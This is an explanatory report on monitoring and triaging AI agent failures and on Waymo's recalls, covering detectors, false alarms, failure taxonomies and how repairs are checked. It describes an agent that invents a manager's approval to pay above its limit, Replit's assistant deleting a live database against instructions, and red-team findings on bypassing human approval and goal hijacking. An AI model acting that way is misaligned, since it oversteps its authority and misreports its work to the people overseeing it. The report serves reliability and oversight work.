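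Judges can also raise too many alarms. Liu and colleagues found that models without special training flagged 42% to 50% of the OpenClawBench runs, although only 14.8% had a labelled fault.

When a program can look up the result, checking it directly is more reliable than asking for an opinion. After an agent claims to have issued a refund, the operator's software can query the payment records. Dubey wrote one check that recalculated a run's stated total from the tool results, and another that tested whether the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical detector caught 54%, with 11 false alarms.

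Rule-based checks can catch a new kind of failure, but only if it breaks a rule someone has already written. For example, a check on totals can flag a wrong total whatever caused the error.

### When failures are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, and the detector catches 90% of such runs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. In 100,000 runs, the operator would get these results:

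| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Normal run | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 168 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.009%. With conformal p-values, a threshold that strict requires at least 11,110 held-out normal runs.

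When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. This is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their runs fail. Naagarajan and Streif calculated how their own detector would perform if failures were rarer, using a threshold that flags 10% of good runs. A quarter of the alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% of the alarms would be real if 1% of runs failed. They conclude that such a detector should rank runs for people to review, not replace the reviewers.

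The detector in the example would still be useful for choosing which runs to review. To find one serious failure, a reviewer would have to read an average of 10,000 runs picked at random, but only 112 flagged runs. Whether reading that many is worth the effort depends on how much harm each failure would do. But automatically stopping every flagged run would interrupt 1,000 good ones, which users may not tolerate for long.

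A second check on the flagged runs can remove many of the false alarms. If it also kept 90% of the real failures and passed only 1% of the false alarms, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. This assumes the two checks' errors are unrelated. If odd but harmless requests tend to trigger both checks, the second removes far fewer false alarms.

Tests on a few dozen healthy runs can't establish false alarm rates this low. Dubey's two checks raised no false alarms in 63 runs, but a check that raises false alarms on 1% of healthy runs would also raise none in 63 runs about half the time.

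### Do tests on known failures say anything about new ones?

When researchers insert failures into a run, they know when each one began, so they can measure how many steps pass before the alarm. They can also create as many failures as they need. But an inserted failure may be easier to detect than a natural one.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a detector on 5,752 good runs and tested it on runs to which GPT-5 had added one to three wrong steps. In one of these, a phone customer's agent checks roaming charges, upgrades a handset and then, for no reason, searches for new apps to download. The detector's F1 scores were between 0.88 and 0.94. Advani had chosen the threshold using other anomalies GPT-5 had produced the same way, so the test contained little that was new.

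Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections of runs with real failures or security problems. It flagged 86% of the runs in one and 92% in the other. Neither collection contained normal runs, so the false alarm rate on them could not be measured, and a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to detect faults, using about 60,000 runs, half of them with an inserted fault. To see whether it would generalise, they trained a version without any tasks in which the agent acts in a simulated physical environment, then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a version that had trained on them. This is good evidence that the detector can recognise known faults in unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't show whether the detector can recognise new faults, because the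 same three types of fault appeared in both training and testing.

Dubey came closer to testing new failures by letting some occur on their own. With the model set to generate text more randomly than usual, 11 of 30 runs failed. Seven simply stopped, and three contained invented counts. The detectors caught one of those three, and overall they did worse than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. Even after Dubey recalibrated for the extra randomness, 36% of healthy runs triggered alarms. Eleven failures are too few to give a reliable rate, but they don't support assuming that results on inserted failures carry over to failures that occur on their own.

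A fairer test would hold out an entire failure mode, both the behaviour and its cause, while designers train the detector, choose its features and set its threshold. This applies even to one-class detectors, which never train on failures, because their designers look at failures when deciding what to measure. After the first version missed corrupted data, Dubey added features that compare tool results with the agent's query, and these roughly doubled the detection of such failures. That is sensible engineering, but the improved figure is for a failure that the designer already knew about.

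Researchers could repeat the test with each known failure mode held out in turn. The spread of results would give a rough idea of how well the detector might catch a new failure mode, though the estimate would probably be optimistic because the test includes only modes that somebody managed to find. The test also needs normal runs from the same period, including unfamiliar ones that the agent handled well. People should identify the failures by some means other than the detector, such as customer complaints or a random sample, because otherwise the failures it misses won't be counted.

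Natural failures are scarce, though. Researchers need about 35 failures to measure a 90% detection rate to within ten percentage points. If one run in 10,000 fails, collecting that many takes about 350,000 runs, and far more if each failure mode needs its own estimate.

An operator with a long enough history can run a version of this test on its own records. For each failure it has found, engineers fit the detector only to runs from before the failure first occurred. They then replay the later runs in order and check whether the detector would have raised an alarm before somebody noticed the problem. This works only if the old logs still exist and the engineers use the detector as it was designed at the time, without features added because of that failure.

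## Deciding whether a failure is new, and what caused it

An operator who receives an alarm or a complaint knows only that something may have gone wrong. Someone still has to find out what happened, whether it has happened before and how urgent it is. Engineers call this work triage.

### Triage, step by step

Suppose an agent handles payments to a company's suppliers and may pay invoices of up to $500 without approval. A clerk notices a $900 payment. The agent wrote in its note that a manager had approved it, but no manager had.

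Engineers first try to reproduce the event. They rerun the agent from the recorded conditions in a copy of the system where payments have no effect, and they do this many times because agents vary between runs. If the agent invents an approval in one run out of ten, ten reruns have a 35% chance of missing it. Engineers need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reruns also show whether the agent fails on this invoice every time or on any invoice occasionally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random.

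A failed run is not always the agent's fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs of a tool-using agent and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

Next, someone describes the behaviour in plain words before anyone proposes a label, for example "the agent recorded an approval that nobody had given, then paid an invoice above its limit". Calling this a hallucination would assume a cause. One run may contain several problems. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), reviewers gave each of 263 failures a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supported and that explained the outcome. They gave secondary labels to separate problems, such as an agent carrying a known failure forward. In the invoice example, the primary label would cover the invented approval, and a secondary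 label would record that the payment system never checked it.

The engineers then look for a match in their catalogue of known failures. They don't yet know the cause, so they can compare only the behaviour, and any match is provisional. They can test a match by asking whether the repair for the old failure would have prevented this one.

A failure needs two severity ratings, one for actual harm and one for potential harm. The actual harm in this case is small, because the supplier was genuine and the company can recover the money. The potential harm is whatever the same behaviour could do within the agent's permissions, perhaps paying a fraudulent invoice for $90,000. An operator who rated only actual harm would have ranked Waymo's school-bus fault near the bottom, because it had caused no known collisions.

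Boston and colleagues define the levels of their scale by consequence. A catastrophic failure compromises the whole process and requires an immediate halt, and a critical one produces materially wrong results. Marginal failures leave the results degraded but usable, and negligible ones hardly matter. In principle, their method also considers how likely a failure is to recur and how much of the system it affects. Their trial used severity alone, because estimating the other two requires a deployment record. An operator facing a new failure has no such record of it either, so the first decision has to rest mostly on potential severity.

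A single score that combines the severity and frequency of failures can mislead. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations, then subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks, though few operators would consider them equally safe. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging can hide rare catastrophes.

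### How researchers build a taxonomy

Operators start with a nearly empty catalogue of failures, so many begin with a published taxonomy. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a common choice for systems in which several language-model agents work together. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2025 after six expert annotators studied seven popular agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks.

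The annotators used grounded theory, a method from social science. They began without a list of categories, named the problems they saw in the records, and kept comparing and merging those names as they read more. This produced 14 failure modes in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the shares below.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | Agent disobeys the task, repeats steps or loses the conversation history |
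| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Verification | 21% | Agent stops too early or approves a wrong result |

To check the definitions, annotators labelled the same runs independently and compared the results. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

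Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.44/0.50, or 0.88. MAST's annotators reached 0.88 after several rounds of revision.

The kappa of 0.88 indicates strong agreement among the human annotators, which shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently. It doesn't show that the list is complete, since annotators who all overlook the same problem will still agree. The researchers also built a language-model judge to apply the labels at a larger scale, but the kappa doesn't cover the judge's labels. Dubey reports that the annotated collection contains more than 1,600 runs.

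A MAST label also describes what happened, which may not be why the run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the labels to successful runs as well as failed ones. With the model Gemini-3-Flash, 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones had the label "incorrect verification". With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. An engineer therefore can't conclude from that label alone that incorrect verification caused a GPT-OSS run to fail.

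Microsoft built its taxonomy of failures in AI agents from predictions. Its staff drew on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) and some early experience. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presented the first version as a continuation of the lists of security failures that the company began publishing in 2019.

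Microsoft revised its taxonomy a year later, after its red team, whose job is to attack systems to find their weaknesses, had spent 12 months testing deployed agents. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the tests confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. The revision added seven categories. One covers agents that trust another agent's false claims about its permissions, and another covers misleading material that enters a session early and biases later steps. No single step in such a session looks clearly abnormal, so a reviewer has to examine the whole session, and most of the systems Microsoft tested had no way to do that.

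Not all seven were new phenomena. Microsoft's staff separated "goal hijacking" from the older category of agent compromise because the first version had not clearly distinguished how an attacker takes control from what the attacker wants. A catalogue can therefore grow through finer distinctions, even when systems still fail in the same ways.

MAST covers agent failures on ordinary tasks, while Microsoft's list mainly covers attacks, so an operator needs something like both. Neither has an obvious place for the payment agent's invented approval. In MAST it might count as disobeying the task. Microsoft's closest category is bypassing human approval, the weakness its red team exploited most consistently, but the payment agent invented the approval without being attacked.

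### When no label fits

Taxonomies reflect the systems their authors studied. MAST's annotators looked at agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their own private information and work for different people. Three MAST modes, including conversation resets, don't arise in that setting. Other failures there have no MAST equivalent. Several of these, such as "undiscovered capability", concern how agents find and delegate to each other.

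When a failure doesn't fit any category well, people often give it the nearest label. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers analysed agents that forecast prediction markets together. They described one failure as anchoring on a midpoint while seeking consensus. They acknowledged that it "does not map cleanly" to MAST and filed it as closest to mode 2.4, which they describe as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists mode 2.4 as withholding information, so pooling the two papers' counts by code would combine different failures.

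Some labelling schemes have no option for a failure that fits none of their types. Liu and colleagues derived five types of anomaly for OpenClawBench by reading runs and merging overlapping patterns, then required every candidate anomaly to match one of the five. This makes the labels easier to use for training a detector, but a sixth type could never appear in the results.

Recording a failure under a category that doesn't fit can mislead the people who have to fix it. If an operator records the invented approval as "disobeyed instructions", someone may add a firmer instruction to the agent's prompt and close the case. When the failure happens again, it is counted under the old category, and engineers may conclude that an earlier repair has stopped working.

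The remedy is to allow "none of these" as an answer and to review the cases that receive it regularly. Software can group their plain-language descriptions by similarity, as in the clustering of whole runs described earlier. A person then reads each group and decides whether its cases share a behaviour and a likely cause. If they do, reviewers name and define the group, then recheck old cases that may belong in it. Because the grouping depends on wording, "made up an approval" and "paid without authorisation" may end up in different groups even though they describe the same failure. A single group may also contain cases with two different causes.

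### Locating the cause in a run

The wrong result usually appears at the end of a run, but the mistake that caused it may be many steps earlier. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out when comparing the rankings, so at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, because the retrieved table was correct and step 19 only repeated the mistake.

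Who&When, a 2025 study, collected 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, and tested whether language models could identify them. The model either read the whole run at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining steps contained the error. The best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

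Later results are much better. Deng and colleagues reran the original methods with 2026 models and compared them with their own method. Theirs maps how each step uses the results of earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards.

| Method and model | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods in the 2025 study | 53.5% | 14.2% | |
| Whole run at once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
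| Repeated halving, Qwen3.8-Max | 64.1% | 37.5% | 63.0% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

The DeFA figures are the developers' own, but *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar ones for a different method, which identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of cases and the step in 50.0%. DeFA's gain is mostly in naming the exact step. DeepSeek, given the whole run at once, came within three steps of the error about as often as DeFA did, so the simpler method may be nearly as useful to an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early in the run. A method that favours early steps would therefore do well on this collection but might do worse on an agent that makes its mistakes late.

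The labels in Who&When rest on human judgement about what would have happened without the error. *Who&When Pro* avoids this by creating the failures. Its developers insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails, so they know what caused the failure (*ReCast*, 2026). The collection has 12,326 such runs. On 300 of them, DeFA found the exact step where the error was inserted in up to 80.3% of cases but named the right kind of error in at most 41.0%.

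Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for Dubey's monitors, so the 80.3% is probably too high for real incidents. The 41.0% matters more for triage. The method chose the wrong error type more often than not, even though its list always included the right one. Every error in the test was of a type on the list, so the test gives no evidence that a model can recognise a new kind of failure. For now, automatic attribution is a good way to decide which part of a long run to read first, but a person should decide whether the failure is new.

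Engineers can test whether a step caused a failure by correcting it and replaying the run. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on data from such replays, and that model outperformed much larger general-purpose models on Who&When. An operator needs several corrected and several uncorrected replays, because some runs would succeed on a second attempt without the correction. The method also has difficulty when a run contains two independent mistakes that are each enough to ruin it. The run still fails if only one is corrected, so neither is decisive by Deng and colleagues' definition.

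Once engineers know the step where the agent went wrong, they still need to find out why. Suppose the reruns of the $900 payment show that the agent invents approvals only when the approvals database fails to respond in time. That suggests a cause, and engineers can then search old logs for payments above the limit that followed a timeout and have no matching entry from a manager.

The search finds 14 earlier cases. The first was on 3 May and the clerk noticed the problem on 20 June, so the detection lag, the time between a failure's first occurrence and the operator's recognition of it, was 48 days. If the company installed a new model on 1 May and the search finds no cases in the months before, the update is the most likely cause. If the search had instead found cases from the previous year, the failure would have existed before the update and gone unnoticed. Either way, the operator can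 now compare the number of cases with the number of payments made, and has a list of payments to check.

### How much remains unseen

A catalogue that rarely gains an entry may be nearly complete. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If N is the number of failures recorded and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, then

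P(next failure is a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

With 120 failures and 12 types seen once, the estimated chance that the next failure is a new type is 12/120, or 10%. This works because 12 of the 120 failures have no match among the other 119, so each would have looked new compared with the rest. If the next failure comes from the same mixture, it should be new about as often.

Twelve is a small number, so the estimate is rough. A common approximation for its standard error is √[N₁(1 − N₁/N) + 2N₂] / N, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are eight such types, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 18%.

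The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers divide failures into types. If they decide that nine of the 12 singletons are variants of known types, three remain and the estimate falls to 2.5%. If they instead count the same failure in different tools as separate types and end up with 40 singletons, it rises to 33%. The agent is the same in both cases, so reviewers have to settle their rule for what counts as a separate type before they calculate, and keep to it when they compare quarters. Careless triage that forces new failures into old labels removes singletons and makes the catalogue look more complete than it is.

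The method assumes that conditions stay the same. A new model or a new group of customers can bring failures that the old record gives no information about. Successful repairs also change the result. Suppose the 120 failures came from 10,000 runs, and engineers then eliminate common types that accounted for 60 of them. Among the types that can still occur, the record now holds 60 failures with 12 singletons, so the next failure has a 20% chance of being new. The agent fails half as often, but new types still appear at about the same rate per run, 12 in 10,000 or roughly one in 830. This rate is more useful to an operator who keeps making repairs.

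The estimate also doesn't measure how many types remain or how bad they are. The unseen 10% could be one fairly common failure or thousands of very rare ones. And the estimate covers only failures that somebody notices. If no one checks whether approvals are real, invented approvals won't be counted in N₁ or N.

### Shared incident records

A failure that one company has seen only once may have occurred at many others. Aviation has the best-known system for finding this out. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report errors and near misses in confidence. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and they issue alerts about urgent hazards. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional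 violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this does not cover accidents or crimes.

People therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often mistakes happen. A rise may mean more mistakes or only more willingness to report them.

For agents, the most developed shared record covers security flaws in the surrounding software. Microsoft counts 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 2025 in software for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each has an identifier that any company can look up. The record would not include a case where an agent claims an approval it never received, since the software may be working as written.

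Other incidents reach the public mainly through the press. Rabanser and colleagues take some of their examples from news coverage, such as Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, also draws heavily on news reports, so it misses most failures that a company fixes quietly. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from live deployments, but the catalogue concentrates on runaway loops and overspending. In 2024 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, started a scheme for members to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents, which is closer to the aviation model.

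Researchers have published far more failed runs than companies have. *CatchBench* (2026) lists several annotated collections, including one of 200 runs and another of 204 from agents that operate a computer screen. These runs come from benchmark tasks, so they can help an operator recognise a failure but not judge how common it is in service.

A report would need to describe the behaviour, the conditions, the software versions, the cause, how the engineers established it, and the number of runs in which the failure could have occurred to be useful to another operator. Some of these details could identify a customer or help an attacker, so whoever runs the record would have to edit the reports, as NASA's analysts do. Contributors would also need to use the same names for the same failures. Existing catalogues list "runaway loops", "infinite loops" and, in MAST, "step repetition", and nobody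 can tell whether these are the same failure without the underlying runs.

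## Containing a new failure and checking the repair

An operator often has to act before anyone knows what caused a new failure. It must first contain the failure by preventing further harm while engineers investigate. The repair comes later, and someone then has to check that it worked. Waymo's recall reports are the best public record of these steps because they include dated accounts of what the company knew and did.

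A software recall is mostly a legal step. The company notifies the regulator of a safety defect, but no car has to be taken to a garage, and the repair may already be in place. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, covers 1,212 Waymo driving systems with software older than the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo submitted the report six months after that release.

### Pause, narrow, roll back or patch

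An operator has four main ways to respond, and often uses more than one.

| Response | What the operator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops the system, or the whole fleet | Ends the useful work too, and stopping suddenly can do harm |
| Narrow the operating scope | Excludes the places, conditions or tasks where the failure occurs | Fails if the same conditions turn up elsewhere |
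| Roll back | Reinstalls an earlier version | Works only if the earlier version did not have the fault |
| Patch | Changes the system to remove the cause | Takes time, and may miss a cause or add a new fault |

If the payment agent invents a manager's approval when the approvals database fails to respond, the company could pause the agent. But if the agent stops between sending a payment and recording it, someone may pay the same invoice twice. The company could also limit the agent to drafting payments for a clerk to send. If the failure began with a new model, the company could go back to the old one, provided the supplier still offers it.

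Engineers could also patch the failure in two different ways. They could train or instruct the agent not to invent approvals, or they could change the payment system to refuse any payment above $500 without a matching entry in the approvals database. The second patch doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but it blocks the bad payment whatever led the agent to attempt it.

Operators can pause a system or narrow its scope without first knowing what caused the failure. A rollback requires at least good evidence that an update caused it, and a patch usually requires a diagnosis.

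### School buses: a patch, then more violations

Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 introduced the fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses. Most of the dates below come from Waymo's recall report to NHTSA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
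| 25 September | First of 12 related citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a patch outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the patch in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
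| November 2026 | NHTSA begins to investigate whether the patch worked |

Waymo found the event of 22 September, which led to no citation, through field monitoring. But its engineers did not identify the failure mode until October, so the detection lag was between nine and 38 days.

An Atlanta television station broadcast video that September of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for the agency's investigation. Since Waymo gives no exact day, it is unclear whether its engineers understood the fault before NHTSA started asking about it.

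The patch reached the first cars 44 days after the first known event, and the whole fleet after 56 days. Waymo's account lists no restriction on where or when the cars drove during those weeks. A rollback should have been possible in principle, because the behaviour had not occurred before the August release. Waymo does not explain why it chose a patch instead, but two plausible reasons are that the old version lacked other improvements and that rolling back a fleet also takes time and testing.

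School buses run at predictable hours, so Waymo could also have limited when and where its cars drove. Authorities in Texas asked it to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Robot Report describes how the Austin school district had by then recorded 19 violations and told NHTSA that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would fix the problem. The staged installation lasted until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, but that can't explain what happened in January.

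NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January, when an empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up children and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

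The November patch stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for the bus, but it could not have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer. The January event was therefore a different failure mode, and the patch may have worked as its designers intended. Someone checking the repair needed to ask whether anything could still make a car pass a stopped bus, not only whether the diagnosed fault was gone.

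In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA observed that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

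Neither statement measures how well the patch worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the patch. The period afterwards lasted nearly a year and included perhaps 35 weeks of school. If there were two violations a week before the patch and 0.6 a week after it, the totals would be 18 before and 21 after. Most violations would then come after the patch, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70%. The fleet also grew, which would add to the later count.

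Waymo's figure has the opposite problem, because cars meet few school buses during the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. The first known event led to no citation. To judge the repair, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, how many they passed, and why they passed each one. Even if violations fell sharply, NHTSA would still need to know why any continued.

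### Flooded roads: a narrower scope on the first day

Waymo responded much faster on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The sensors worked, and the fault was in the software's response to what they detected.

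Waymo narrowed the operating scope that same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems.

A rollback would probably not have helped here. The recalled systems dated back to March 2022, which suggests that the fault was old and that it took a particular kind of flood to expose it. The event on 20 April that prompted the recall may therefore not have been the first time a Waymo car drove into deep water.

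The narrower scope did not fully contain the problem. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restriction had covered higher-speed roads. Either the cars in May were on slower streets and the restriction was too narrow, or they were on fast roads and Waymo had failed to predict where the water would be, which a weather-based restriction depends on.

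When Waymo filed the recall in early May, it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA accepted the report but marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended version. Keeping cars away from floods reduces the risk while it works, but it doesn't fix their failure to stop when they reach one.

### Closed freeway lanes: from a repair to a ban

Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025. The first construction-zone failures in its recall report happened in Phoenix the following April. One car drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its operations staff and systems learned of closures and responded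 to them.

Those measures were aimed at planned and announced closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

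Waymo started installing new software on 16 June. The software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also enabled more help from remote staff in these zones. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November Waymo changed the cars' approved scope so that they would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes coned off for roadworks, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a machine translation of a Reuters report.

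The three events show that the new restriction had not contained the failure, but they don't establish that it made matters worse. At a rate of eight events in 37 days, three days would bring 0.65 on average. If the events were independent, chance would produce three or more in that time only about 3% of the time. But several cars can meet the same badly marked closure on the same night, so three cars on one day may be a single problem.

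On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) modified the state permit it issues to Waymo to exclude freeways, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban also covers driverless testing on freeways. The DMV called the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed to the construction workers in the zones the cars had entered.

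One incident it cited involved three cars in a construction closure near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that this car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other US markets. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, to address the closed-lane problem. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 events, and its overall crash record remained much better than that of human drivers. The DMV acted without waiting for a crash because the same dangerous behaviour had recurred despite an earlier restriction and a repair, CBS News reported.

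The ban also changed who decides whether the repair is good enough. In June, Waymo decided this itself and began returning to freeways nine days after the first cars received the update. Now the DMV must see evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, which cover much more than the fault in the recall. It will also review the corrections before deciding. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes the standard as "sufficient evidence" of safe freeway operation, which does not specify how much evidence is needed.

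According to Rivers, the ban was still in force on 30 November and Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane recall. Meanwhile, Waymo could gather evidence with people at the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company might run such tests outside California.

### How long each step took

Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, on the same day, after a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer and it moved forward into another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

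The cases differ widely in how quickly Waymo acted. All the intervals below start at the first known event.

| Failure | First known event | First response that Waymo reported | Repair on all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Decision to patch, after 38 days | After 56 days |
| Driving into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Narrower scope, same day | Final remedy still in development when Waymo filed the recall |
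| Passing ramp-closure signs | 11 April 2026 | Committee review, after 9 days | After 79 days |
| Driving between cones | 18 May 2026 | Freeway restriction, after 1 day | After 42 days |
| Losing sight of a police officer | 8 May 2026 | Software update, after about 4 months | After 182 days |

Part of the difference is how obvious each failure was. One car in floodwater is clearly a problem, but one car that creeps past a school bus could be an isolated error, and someone has to connect it with others. The Phoenix case was similar to the school bus case. The first event happened eight days before the five events of 19 April, but Waymo's committee began its review only after those five.

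Containing a failure also depends on whether the operator has a convenient way to restrict the system. Waymo can take its cars off freeways and still run a taxi service. If the fault is in how the cars respond to police directing traffic by hand, no map change will avoid it, because that can happen at any intersection. The operator then has to choose between running with the fault and stopping much more of the service.

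Waymo responded to the flood within hours and to the cones within a day, but both problems returned. The fast responses limited how many cars could fail in the following days, but whether the problems recurred depended on whether the restriction and the repair covered the full range of causes.

### Checks after a repair

The most direct way to check a repair is to recreate the original failure. Engineers run the old software on the recorded situation until it fails, then run the new software on the same situation. If the old version doesn't fail, the new version's success isn't evidence that the repair worked, because the recreation may have lost whatever caused the problem.

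Next they vary the situation. For closed lanes, they could change the spacing of the cones, the lighting, the number of lanes and the traffic alongside. They should also test other ways the same behaviour could arise. For school buses, this would have included giving the car a wrong answer from remote staff and checking whether it drove on while the stop arm was still visible to its cameras.

A repair can cause new problems. After the school-bus patch, for example, engineers would want to confirm that the cars still moved aside for an ambulance. Similarly, a stricter rule against unapproved payments might lead an agent to leave valid invoices unpaid. Testers therefore need to check ordinary cases as well as failures.

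The operator can then release the repair in stages, with each increase in exposure depending on the results so far. For a rare failure, this mostly checks for side effects. Waymo installed its school-bus patch this way over 12 days, which is long enough to catch obvious new problems. But the 12 known citations had occurred over about seven weeks, so a few cars over a few days would have encountered the original fault rarely, if at all.

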